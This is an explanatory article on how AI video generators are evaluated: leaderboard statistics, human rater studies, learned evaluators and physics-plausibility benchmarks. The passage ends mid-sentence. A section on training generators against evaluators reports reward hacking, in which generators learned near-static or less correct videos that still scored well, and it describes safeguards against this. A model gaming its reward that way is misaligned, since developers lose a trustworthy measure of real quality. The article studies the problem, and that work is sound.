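Only the gaps between ratings have meaning, because adding 500 to every rating would change no prediction. Each leaderboard therefore picks its own starting point. The testing company Artificial Analysis, for example, sets one version of the generator Kling 3.0 to 1,000 on its text-to-video boards.

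Rating gaps aren't always comparable between studies either. *T2AV-Compass* (2025), a benchmark for video with sound, had people compare models on 50 prompts and rated Veo 3.1 at 2,607 and Wan 2.6 at 2,203. On the usual scale, that gap implies that Veo wins 91% of the time, but it won 76.5% of their direct comparisons. The last model was 2,398 points behind Veo, which on the same scale would mean winning about one comparison in a million, a rate too low to estimate from 50 prompts.

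Giving each model a single rating also assumes that if most voters prefer A to B and B to C, most prefer A to C. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, because each group cares about a different quality. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If voters compare every pair equally often, all three models get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. If voters never compare A with C, A ends up 240 points above C, although most voters would choose C.

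### How much a lead can mean

If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from about 30 to 175 rating points. With 10,000 votes and the same win rate, the interval narrows to between 93 and 107. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that make videos by writing code, estimates its intervals by redrawing the votes at random 2,000 times and refitting the ratings. Its top two systems were 39 points apart, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't tell from the votes which was better.

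More votes don't make up for having too few prompts. Suppose model A makes the better video for 60% of all possible prompts, and voters always agree on which is better. With 50 prompts, A's measured win rate could easily fall anywhere from 46% to 74%, however many people vote. With 1,000 prompts, the range is 57% to 63%. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* partly acknowledges this problem, noting that its intervals treat every vote as independent and so may be slightly too narrow if votes on the same prompt or by the same person are related.

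Ratings also move when the pool of models changes. In June 2025, *Seedance 1.0* reported a text-to-video rating of 1,314 ±12 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, 61 points ahead of Google's Veo 3. *Waver* (2025), ByteDance's report on another model, put Seedance 1.0 at 1,286 ±6 by 22 July, with a 45-point lead. By then, many more votes had come in and new models had joined, including Waver. Seedance's two intervals don't overlap, so the margin of error on one day doesn't cover how far a rating may drift later.

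### The public leaderboards in 2026

The best-known open leaderboard is Arena, formerly LMArena. As *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes, users see the outputs of two anonymous models side by side and vote for the one they prefer, so a single ranking combines visual quality, motion, coherence and prompt adherence. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) invited people to generate videos and vote in a Discord server, which suggests that its voters were mostly enthusiasts. The table shows how the top of the text-to-video board changed.

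| Date | Votes | Models | Leader | Leader's rating | Leader's possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 106,254 | 26 | Google | 1,383 ±14 | 1–4 |
| 6 March 2026 | 246,783 | 37 | Google | 1,381 ±16 | 1–6 |
| 12 May 2026 | 420,893 | 39 | ByteDance | 1,457 ±9 | 1 |

In March, Arena (2026) listed six models that could each have been first, given the uncertainty. In May, ByteDance was the clear leader, but it was only 22 points ahead of Alibaba, so voters would be expected to prefer its videos about 53% of the time. This shows that a statistically solid lead can still be too small for most users to notice.

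Arena's rankings change quickly. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three in the first week of September but was eighth by the week of 9 to 15 November, just behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese news site IT之家. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison of four other models, reports that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video boards on 5 November.

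Artificial Analysis no longer counts public votes in its rankings, which now come from evaluators it has screened. Text-to-video evaluators judge 1,000 prompts with sound or 500 without, spread evenly over uses such as advertising and abilities such as physics. They see short hints about what each prompt tests. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), an enthusiastic article about the start-up Sand.ai, reported on 26 November that the company's new model, MAGI-2, had taken first place on the image-to-video board. MAGI-2 came out after Gemini took the lead on Arena, so the two results don't show that the leaderboards disagree.

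Labs also run private votes. NVIDIA has an internal arena tool in which annotators judge visual quality and how well a video follows its prompt. The owner of each arena can add instructions. Labs that publish such results choose the prompts and the competing models, so an outside ranking is a useful check, though a lab can still choose which outside ranking to advertise.

### What else can decide a vote

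Sound can change how models rank. Artificial Analysis keeps separate boards for silent video and video with sound, and its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* gave these ratings for both in mid-2026, when public votes still counted.

| Model | Silent | With sound |
|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,357 | 1,211 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,273 | 1,211 |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1,250 | 1,093 |
| LTX-2 Pro | 1,134 | 904 |
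| LTX-2.3 Fast | 1,125 | 976 |

Each column has its own starting point, so only gaps within a column are meaningful. HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points without sound but had no lead with it. LTX-2 Pro was slightly ahead of LTX-2.3 Fast on silent video but 72 points behind it with sound. The two boards collect separate votes, so sound may not fully explain these changes. The silent ranking is still the better guide for choosing a model for silent clips.

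Resolution seems to have mattered less on the board with sound. Seedance 2.0, one of the two joint leaders, made its videos at 720p, and the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 scored only six points above the 720p version, with a margin of error of about nine points on each. The two Kling versions are also different product tiers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. Artificial Analysis now levels the loudness of all videos with sound, shows nothing above 1080p and never enlarges a smaller video. It turns on automatic prompt rewriting if a model's developer recommends it, so some votes also depend on how well a language model rewrote the prompt.

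Viewing time limits what people can notice. Evaluators at Artificial Analysis can vote once each video has played for eight seconds, and most videos last ten, so an error in the last two seconds, such as a dog losing a leg, could go unseen and not affect the vote. MAGI-2 can make a 30-second video in one go, but a test of ten-second clips can't show whether the later parts stay consistent.

When voters are asked only which video they prefer, a striking video can also beat a correct one. One video may show a terrier running in golden evening light without its paws ever touching the sand, while another shows a dull but faultless run. If most voters choose the first, the ranking correctly records what they liked. IT之家's notes on Arena describe its scores as subjective preference rather than a test of absolute ability. The Markup's dance videos show that all the leading models in a test can fail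 a request, but not how often voters choose a better-looking video despite such failures.

Finally, human votes cover only the videos that were delivered. In VibeVideoBench, some agents delivered no video for some tasks. The human ranking correlated at 0.98 with an automatic judge's ranking of the delivered videos, but at only 0.77 when a missing video counted as zero. Counting failures this way moved one system from fourth place to seventh and another from ninth to sixth. A similar choice arises when a model refuses a prompt. On its editing boards, Artificial Analysis rates a model only on the prompts it completed. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE scores a refusal as zero, as 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) explains, and this lowered the October scores of Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. Leaving refusals out suits a user whose requests are never refused, but a user who needs every video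 delivered is better served by counting them as zero.

### Disagreement, training and cost

An even split of votes between two videos can mean that nobody sees a difference, or that half the voters strongly prefer one and half the other. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases alike. Allowing ties helps to separate them, and people do use ties. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests whether generators can predict what happens next in a scene, the fitted tendency to declare a tie was about twice as high for human experts as for an AI judge.

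Researchers seldom measure how much their raters agree. In the survey by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, most human studies used raters the researchers had recruited themselves, but only eight papers reported training such raters and only two measured their agreement. Many papers tested fewer than 100 videos per model. The size and cropping of a video can affect which one raters choose, but only nine papers described the screen that raters saw and none published its code, so most of these studies would be impossible to repeat exactly.

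Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose a standard procedure in which raters study definitions and examples, then compare two videos separately on picture quality, consistency over time, motion, match with the text, ethics and overall preference. Before training, the recruited raters did poorly, mainly because they understood the definitions differently. After training, their judgments were comparable to those of annotators from crowdsourcing platforms. This supports giving clear instructions, but some questions still combine several qualities. When judging motion, for example, raters choose the video that is more natural, smooth and consistent with physical laws.

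Raters who have learned a researcher's definitions agree more with one another, but they may agree less with ordinary viewers. The hints at Artificial Analysis may have the same effect, because they direct attention to faults that a casual viewer might ignore. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the ranking is meant to predict what people will enjoy or to identify what models get wrong.

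Inattention is easier to deal with. About one in five text-to-video matchups at Artificial Analysis is a check with an answer that people overwhelmingly agree on, and evaluators who fail lose all their votes from that session. If a session had ten checks and the pass mark were eight, someone clicking at random would pass about 5% of the time. The checks can't catch an error that nearly everyone misses, because the expected answers come from other people.

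The number of pairings grows quickly as models are added. Comparing every pair among 10 models takes 45 pairings, and the 39 models on Arena's May board would take 741, each needing many votes. Bradley-Terry can rank models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them, so not every pair needs votes. The procedure from Zhang, Ma and colleagues uses automatic scores to choose which pairs to show first, then uses the gap between two models' ratings to decide whether to collect more votes. It produced a similar ranking with about half the annotations.

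### People as the test for automatic scores

Despite these problems, researchers still validate automatic metrics against human choices, as VBench and the 2018 study of FVD both did. An open prompt has no correct video to check against, and most generated videos are for people to watch. WorldJen treats its human ranking as the ground truth that an automatic judge should reproduce.

High agreement between a metric and human votes shows only that the metric predicts how those voters answer the question they were asked. If voters reward glossy pictures, a metric that measures gloss will agree with them. Seedance 2.0 presents its first place on Arena as proof that its gains on ByteDance's own benchmark "translate directly into stronger human preference". That may well be true, but Arena voters and the benchmark could both favour gloss, so their agreement is weak evidence that the events in the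 videos are right.

Some errors are hard to find just by watching a video. In a demonstration by Sand.ai, MAGI-2 received a picture of an unsolved 9-by-9 sudoku and generated a video in which the correct digits appear one by one. A voter comparing that video with another model's would have to check the rows, columns and boxes to find a wrong digit, and would probably just choose the video with neater handwriting. Physical errors can be just as hard to see. Few people will notice if a ball falls slightly too slowly, but an engineer using the video to train a robot would need to know.

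Pairwise votes also barely measure variety, because raters see only one video per model for each prompt, as in the 2018 study. Artificial Analysis even uses the same seed for every model that accepts one.

Ratings can hide differences in reliability in the same way. If one model makes a superb video half the time and a useless one otherwise, while another always makes a decent one, each wins half of their matches and their ratings are equal. Yet the first model is better for someone who can make several attempts, and the second is better for someone who needs a usable video straight away. DoNews built its comparison around this problem, counting failed attempts in the cost of a finished video.

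## Can a trained model stand in for human judges?

A developer who tests a new version of a generator every day can't collect thousands of votes on each one. Many developers instead use a learned evaluator, a model that predicts how people would judge a video. It is usually a vision-language model. Researchers either train it on human judgments or prompt a general-purpose model, such as Gemini, with questions about the video. Both kinds need only the video and its prompt, so they can score a video without comparing it to a reference.

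### Training on ratings or on choices

*VideoScore* (2024) replaced the layer of a model that outputs words with one that outputs five numbers, one for each quality, and trained the model to minimise the squared difference between these numbers and people's ratings.

Pairwise training uses choices instead. The evaluator gives each video $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ for its prompt $y$. For a pair in which people preferred $x^w$ to $x^l$, the loss is

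$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x^w,y)-r(x^l,y))}}$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry win probability that leaderboards use, on a different scale. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred video leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators rate videos and choose between pairs of them, so that they could directly compare training on ratings with training on choices. Models trained on the choices were consistently more accurate. The researchers think this is because people can often pick the better of two videos that they would rate the same.

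They also allowed for ties, making the probability that video A wins

$$P(A \text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+\theta\,e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

with $\theta=5$. Two videos with equal scores then each win one time in six and tie the rest of the time. Without this change, the evaluator often gave clearly different scores to videos that people considered equal.

The resulting evaluator, VideoReward, was trained on 182,000 pairs of videos. Twelve generators made the videos from 16,000 prompts, and professional annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt. VideoReward receives two frames per second, so a ten-second clip becomes 20 images. It scores visual and motion quality before it processes the prompt, so the prompt can't affect those two scores.

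He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoScore2*, wanted an evaluator that also explains its scores. Fifteen annotators rated videos from more than 20 generators from 1 to 5 on visual quality, match with the prompt, and physical and common-sense consistency. They also wrote short comments, which Claude 4 Sonnet expanded into longer explanations, adding its own scores. If Claude's score differed from the annotator's by two points, the researchers used the average. If any score differed by three or more, they had Claude score the video again. GPT-5-mini then edited explanations that didn't fit the final score, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur".

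The finished dataset has 27,168 videos. VideoScore2 first learned to imitate its explanations and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model most when all three scores matched the dataset, and not at all if any was off by two or more. Because the researchers made some of the training explanations fit the scores, a convincing explanation from VideoScore2 doesn't prove that the score came from that reasoning.

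### Prompting a general model

The benchmark *WorldJen* sends Gemini 3 Flash a series of frames with questions and a scoring guide for one quality at a time. The questions already describe what the video should show, so the model doesn't receive the original prompt. For subject consistency, it gets 16 frames spread over the whole clip. For flicker, smoothness and physical mechanics, it gets about 12 frames from roughly the first two seconds, on the grounds that motion faults are most visible when an action starts. These checks would miss a fault that appears later, such as a dog losing a leg in the fifth second.

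*FIRM-Video* (2026) combines the two approaches. It splits each prompt into separate requirements, checks each one against the frames, and calculates a score from the results. It then trains an evaluator on 88,044 examples made this way.

A model prompted to write a score as a digit can give a finer score if we average the possible digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it puts a probability of 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the weighted average is 7.4. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave tied scores to about half of the pairs in a sample when only the written digits were used. With weighted averages, ties fell below 1%.

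How often a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on the task and the model. In *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of three raters in 72% of cases for videos that required procedural knowledge, and in 88% to 100% for the other five categories. *VGI-Bench* (2026) tested four models as judges, and agreement ranged from 47.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 73.2% with Gemini 3 Flash.

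### What agreement with people can hide

He, Jiang and colleagues tested VideoScore2 on 500 videos kept out of its training data. The table shows how often several evaluators gave the same score as people, averaged over the three qualities.

| Evaluator | Exact score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | 44.4% | 90.8% |
| VideoScore, version 1.1 | 38.4% | 86.8% |
| DeQA-Score (judges single images) | 32.5% | 81.2% |
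| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 28.9% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 27.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 26.2% | 69.0% |

Random grades would be exactly right 20% of the time and within one point 40% to 60% of the time, so the prompted models did only slightly better than chance on exact scores. The test favours VideoScore2, which was trained on grades from the same annotation project and so had learned how that project used the scale. On VideoGen-RewardBench, Liu and colleagues' set of about 26,500 comparisons, He, Jiang and colleagues measured 51.5% agreement for VideoScore2 with ties included. VideoReward reached 59.7%, and Q-Insight, which judges single images, reached 54.1%.

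In their own test on that benchmark, Liu and colleagues left out ties and found that VideoReward agreed with people 73.6% of the time, against 50.3% for random guessing. Li, He and colleagues tested a much stronger baseline that didn't use the videos. For each pair, it chose the video from the generator that usually beat the other in the rest of the data. This was right 77.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for VideoReward in their run.

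The lookup couldn't replace an evaluator, because it needs existing votes on the same generators and can't choose between two videos from one generator. But it shows that an evaluator could score well by recognising each generator's style. VideoReward may do this to some extent. On a separate set of human comparisons, it overrated the two generators in its training data and underrated the two new ones. Sora, for example, won 61.9% of its comparisons when people judged them and 47.9% when VideoReward did. With only four generators, a pattern like this would arise by chance one time in eight.

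### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what evaluators respond to, Li, He and colleagues made pairs of videos in which one was worse in a known way. For some pairs, they cut a clip into six segments and shuffled them, or held each of a few frames so that the motion stuttered. Neither change adds a new picture, so only the timing differs. For other pairs, they changed one detail of the prompt, used fewer refinement steps or used a weaker generator. They made 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes and tested nine trained evaluators and two prompted models on all the pairs. People judged 45 pairs of each kind.

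The table shows how often four of the evaluators gave the better video a higher score. Ties count as errors.

| What makes one video worse | VideoReward | VideoScore2 | PickScore | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments shuffled | 60.8% | 38.2% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 100% |
| Frames held | 71.6% | 35.9% | 54.2% | 64.7% | 93% |
| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 84.7% | 42.2% | 68.3% | 57.5% | 100% |
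| One detail of the prompt changed | 74.1% | 62.1% | 78.0% | 71.4% | 98% |
| Fewer refinement steps | 78.5% | 47.6% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 84% |
| Weaker generator | 77.9% | 61.0% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 98% |

PickScore, which scores each frame separately, was the best of these at identifying the weaker generator but no better than guessing on shuffled clips. Averaged over all eight changes, it was only 3.6 points behind VideoReward, so most of these pairs can be judged with little understanding of motion. VideoScore2's figures are low partly because it scored 27% of pairs as ties. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

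Results on older benchmarks didn't predict which evaluators would detect shuffling. UnifiedReward-2.0 had the highest accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench (77.5%) but scored only 53.1% on shuffled clips with ties left out.

Li, He and colleagues also used their method to make 160,000 training pairs without human labels, then trained VideoReward further on them to produce IsoVRM-VR. Its accuracy on shuffled clips rose to 89.5%, though the training had included the same kind of shuffling with other prompts. It matched human choices about as often as VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench (73.3% against 73.2%), more often on data from VBench-2.0 (63.5% against 56.3%) and slightly less often on GenAI-Bench (68.2% against 69.9%), a set of two-second clips from early generators. So it is much better than VideoReward at detecting timing errors, but its advantage in predicting human preference is smaller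 and less consistent.

### Faults between the sampled frames

Suppose a dog's leg disappears for five frames of a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second. An evaluator that receives two frames per second gets every twelfth frame, so the chance that its sample includes the fault is 42%. With eight frames spread evenly over the clip, the chance is about 17%. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in video generation, therefore advises researchers to publish how they sampled the frames.

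*CodingVBench* (2026) reports errors of this sort from a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged videos from eight frames. It accepted 12 of 32 videos that people had marked as incomplete after watching them in full. For "arranging flowers", the frames showed recognisable tools and activity, but the task wasn't finished. The model also wrongly rejected a video of a sword fight because it found no contact between the blades. The contact may have fallen between two sampled frames, or the model may have misinterpreted the frames it saw.

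Giving a judge more frames doesn't always help. In *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), average scores from a prompted judge changed only slightly between two, four and eight frames per second, although an average can stay the same while the judge misses brief faults in individual videos. Li, He and colleagues raised the number of frames from four to as many as each evaluator could take. Average accuracy rose by 4.4 points on held frames and by 1.5 points on shuffled clips, but GPT-4.1 got worse at detecting shuffling. Dense sampling makes a repeated frame easier to find, but to detect a shuffle the model has to relate moments that are far apart.

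### Order, length and unfamiliar videos

A judge that compares two videos may favour one because of its position. Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *MEDit-Bench*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to compare two edits of the same long footage and found that its choice depended so heavily on their order that it was unreliable for the task. They counted a win only if the judge chose the same edit in both orders. The problem was milder for the evaluator of video beauty introduced in *AesRM* (2026), whose choice depended on the order in fewer than 20% of pairs, and in around 10% on GenAI-Bench. VideoReward and VideoScore2 avoid the problem because they score one video at a time.

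Evidence on how length affects model judges comes mainly from text. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reviews studies in which the wordiness of an answer influenced language-model judges regardless of its quality. These studies don't establish whether a video judge would favour a longer clip.

Evaluators can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues found that the original VideoScore agreed with people on 71.7% of GenAI-Bench's early clips but only 50.2% of comparisons between newer generators. Li, He and colleagues later measured 61.1% for the same evaluator on the newer set, so the size of the drop depends on the test setup. General evaluators also have trouble with unfamiliar styles. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), they miss qualities that matter in anime, such as stylisation and character consistency.

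### When a generator trains against the evaluator

Developers also use evaluators to improve generators. In a common method, the generator makes several videos for a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the evaluator fails to detect some kinds of flaws, training can lead the generator to make videos that score well despite having them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

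*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a version of the generator Wan2.1. The paper's evaluator scored the generator's compressed internal data while the data still contained noise, which takes less compute than producing finished frames. The evaluator stayed fixed while the generator trained.

| Training step | Evaluator's score | Amount of motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Spread |
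|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 | 0.74 |

The three middle measures come from VBench. Spread is the typical distance between neighbouring videos in the evaluator's feature space, relative to real videos. As the evaluator's score rose, the share of videos with movement fell by more than half and the outputs became more alike. Generated videos also scored higher than real ones. Evaluators that work on finished frames may be harder to exploit, because the generator can't adjust their input as directly.

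However, scores for human preference and visual quality can favour nearly static videos, as Choi, Guo and colleagues found while training video generators (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, 2026).

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, traced this kind of failure to the scores themselves. They copied edited videos so that the copies repeated every second frame, repeated every fourth frame, or froze completely. VideoReward gave its highest motion score to one of these copies in 98% of cases. In a separate test, 25 raters chose the original over the two milder copies in 96% and 98% of votes.

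This seems to contradict the test by Li, He and colleagues, in which VideoReward scored the original above the stuttering copy 71.6% of the time. But the videos differ, since the edits came from older models. If those edits flickered, repeating frames may have made them look steadier.

Training a video generator on an evaluator's scores can also make its videos less correct. Li, He and colleagues trained a version of Wan2.2 on VideoReward's scores, and its VBench-2.0 total rose from 47.3 to 49.0. But its scores fell from 64.4 to 54.8 for mechanics and from 15.7 to 7.4 for following camera instructions. Its variety score rose from 47.6 to 64.3, which suggests that this kind of training doesn't always make outputs more alike, though the variety measure used only ten prompts.

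### What limits the damage

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original generator. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution of videos, $p_\theta$, has moved from the original one, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each video's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a still video and a moving one start out equally likely, and the evaluator wrongly scores the still one a point higher. With $\beta=1$, the generator should make the still one 73% of the time, and with $\beta=0.25$, 98%. A stronger penalty reduces the harm from the evaluator's mistake, but it also holds back real improvements.

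In one experiment, Liu and colleagues made the penalty weaker at the noisier stages of generation. VideoReward scored the trained generator above the original on motion quality in 91.2% of comparisons, but on matching the prompt in only 28.1%. With a constant penalty, the figures were 81.0% and 68.3%. The researchers warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores after people notice a marked drop in quality.

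Adding a second evaluator helps if it detects what the first one misses. When Choi and colleagues added a score that directly tracks motion, movement increased and the overall VBench score also rose. Rewarding motion is risky, however, because shaking every frame at random also produces movement. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore gave their evaluator the differences between successive frames and trained it to reject both frozen and randomly shaken videos. In their tests on two editing systems, motion rose by 1% and 9% during training with this evaluator, but fell by 21% and 42% with VideoScore as the target. When they left the shaken videos out of the evaluator's training, it rejected random shaking only 53% of the time.

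Variety may need a separate safeguard. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, increases the reward for good pictures that differ from the others in their group. It multiplies the existing reward instead of adding a bonus, so a bad picture can't gain reward just by being unusual.

New human data can bring an evaluator up to date with newer generators, as VideoReward's did. But people can't label videos fast enough to keep up with a training run. Su and colleagues found that within a few hundred updates, the generator moved beyond what its evaluator had learned, so they retrained the evaluator throughout the run on the generator's latest videos, along with good and bad real videos that people had already labelled. They also kept the generator's features close to those of the good real videos. After 600 steps, the motion score rose from 68.1 to 86.7, but imaging quality fell from 67.9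 to 64.4. In one run without these constraints on the generator, retraining the evaluator wasn't enough, and the motion score fell from 83.7 at step 350 to 16.7 by step 450.

### Choosing among finished videos

Developers can also use an evaluator without training on its scores, by generating several videos and keeping the one it scores highest. The generator doesn't change, so it can't learn to exploit the evaluator. Li, Gao and colleagues saw no comparable loss of motion when they selected from a model's ordinary outputs.

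The scale of automatic judging is most useful for choosing the best of several videos made from the same prompt. He, Jiang and colleagues had six generators make five videos for each of 500 prompts, or 15,000 videos in total. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need 125 hours. Choosing the best of five with VideoScore2 gave higher VBench scores than choosing at random. VBench is also automatic, so this doesn't prove that people would prefer the chosen videos.

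If a trained model misses problems with motion, this can still affect the choice between videos when one of them barely moves. Developers can test for this by freezing some of their own videos, shuffling their frames or making them stutter, then checking whether the scores fall. They don't need new human votes if the damage is obvious to anyone who watches.

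## Can a video be checked for possible events rather than matching ones?

Suppose a prompt asks for a glass falling off a table onto a tiled floor. A real glass might crack, shatter into ten pieces or two hundred, or bounce without breaking, but it can't fall upwards, stop in mid-air or vanish. A metric that compares the video with a recording of one such fall penalises every outcome except the recorded one. A check of whether the event could have happened penalises only impossible outcomes.

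Physics restricts some moments more than others. A glass dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land, whatever its weight, if air resistance is negligible. At 24 frames per second, the fall lasts about 11 frames, and the glass has one correct height in each. After the impact, the shards can land in countless arrangements, but together they must still make up one glass.

Researchers test whether a video shows possible events by asking judges whether it follows stated rules, by comparing its movement with an equation, or by filming the same real event twice to see how much the outcome varies.

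### Asking whether a video breaks a rule

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) judges each generated video by rules based on what it shows, because generators often stray from the prompt. The researchers chose 197 actions, such as juggling or bending something until it breaks, and had a language model write 20 prompts for each. They tested generators on 590 of the 3,940 prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each video and then listed three rules it should obey, for example that a tennis ball should follow a curved path under gravity. Without seeing the prompt, three people marked each rule as followed, violated or impossible to judge, added any other violations they noticed, and rated the video's overall physics from 1 to 5. They rated prompt adherence separately.

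A video passes only if both average ratings round to 4 or more. In March 2025 the best generator, Wan2.1-14B, passed on 32.6% of prompts and on 21.9% of those for the 60 hardest actions. Some videos failed because they didn't follow the prompt, so these figures understate the share of videos that showed possible events. Generators violated about 40% of the rules about conservation of mass and momentum, but under 20% of those about reflection and buoyancy.

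Annotators agreed with one another 75% to 80% of the time, and automatic judges did much worse. On new prompts, the physics scores from an evaluator trained on the annotators' ratings correlated at 0.37 with people's scores, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

WorldModelBench, another 2025 benchmark, has 350 prompts and uses a yes-or-no judgment for each of five physical laws. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) object that yes-or-no judgments treat a slightly wrong path the same as an object flying upwards, and that recent generators easily get full marks. Their benchmark has 250 prompts and covers 13 laws. People score each video from 1 to 5 on each of the two to four laws relevant to it. After removing careless raters, they kept ratings from 352 people.

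In May 2026, Google's Veo 3.1 and the larger Wan2.2 model tied for first among eight generators, with an average score of 3.28 out of 5. That average also covers prompt adherence and whether objects persist. Wan2.2 scored higher on solid objects (3.23 against 3.12) and Veo on fluids (3.65 against 3.18). When Lin and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves, the halves' rankings of the generators had an average correlation of 0.93.

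They also trained a judge, PhyJudge-9B, and tested it on Veo's videos, which weren't in its training data. Its average scores differed from people's by 3.3%, compared with 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures compare averages, so a judge that scored half the videos too high and half too low could still look accurate.

PhyGround's prompts state the expected outcome. For example, PhyGround extends "A ball rolls across a table" to say that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. Without this addition, the ball could stop before the edge, which is possible but leaves no fall to judge. But because the prompt describes the fall, the test measures whether a generator can depict a fall, not whether it can predict one.

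### Measuring movement against a law

For simple movements, a program can do the checking. It marks the outline of the glass in each frame, follows its centre, and converts pixels to metres if something in the picture shows the scale. It then finds the starting height $h_0$, starting upward speed $v_0$ and acceleration $a$ that best fit the tracked heights $h_t$, and calculates the remaining error over the $T$ frames of the fall:

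$$h(t)=h_0+v_0t-\tfrac12at^2 \qquad\qquad E=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(h_t-h(t)\big)^2}$$

A glass that hangs in the air for a few frames before dropping has a large fitting error. One that falls smoothly at a quarter of the correct acceleration has none, and only the fitted value of $a$, about 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 9.8, indicates a problem. The clip could also be a correct shot played at half speed, so the program needs the scale and the playback speed to determine whether the fall is too slow.

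Tracking also has to be precise. If a metre spans 400 pixels, the distance the glass covers between frames should grow by 6.8 pixels each time. An error of about one pixel in each position makes a single estimate of that growth uncertain by about 2.4 pixels, so the fit needs many frames.

Conservation laws allow a different check. A ball dropped from one metre may bounce back to 60 centimetres, because the impact turns some of its energy into heat and sound, but it can't reach 1.2 metres unless something pushes it. An energy test for bounces should therefore allow losses and penalise gains.

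Morpheus, the benchmark in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025), applies both kinds of check to generated continuations of filmed experiments. According to *PhySimCode* (2026), one score measures how well an object's path fits the equations of motion, using a neural network whose training incorporates those equations. The other measures whether total energy and momentum stay constant.

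*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers far more situations, with 600 scenes that each have a text-only version and a version with a starting image. Of its 25 physical measures, 17 use only numerical measurements, four use a vision-language model, and four combine the two. The researchers set thresholds by hand to convert each measurement to a score from 1 to 5, then rescale the scores to a maximum of 100. In October 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the best text-to-video results but scored only 30.0 on forces and conservation laws.

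To validate the scores, ten people rated videos from three generators, with five prompts for each physical measure. On the measures scored both ways, the numerical scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for the vision-language model, which gave full marks 74% of the time. But the accuracy of the numerical scores depends on the settings. Raising the object detector's confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 cut one correlation with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.13. Chen and colleagues chose the setting that agreed best with people, which may have inflated the final result if they used the same ratings to choose the setting and to validate the scores.

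Human ratings are also an odd standard for a method meant to find errors that people miss, such as a ball that falls slightly too slowly. It would be better to test the program on real footage or simulations where the correct values are known. PVBench has such values for only a few measures, and its developers plan to produce more with physics engines.

*RoboProbe* (2026) applies five measures to robot videos, each specific to a physical law. It includes 761 human-labelled generated videos and 130 real demonstrations. On 130 shared tasks, it ranked five generators by their share of plausible videos. This ranking matched the annotators' exactly, which a random ranking would do one time in 120.

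### Filming the same event twice

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that keeps the reference video but also measures how much a real event varies. The researchers staged 66 events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each one twice from three angles. A generator receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, plus a description if it accepts text, and must produce the next five seconds.

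A program marks every pixel that changes noticeably between frames and compares these motion maps, $M$, for the real and generated videos:

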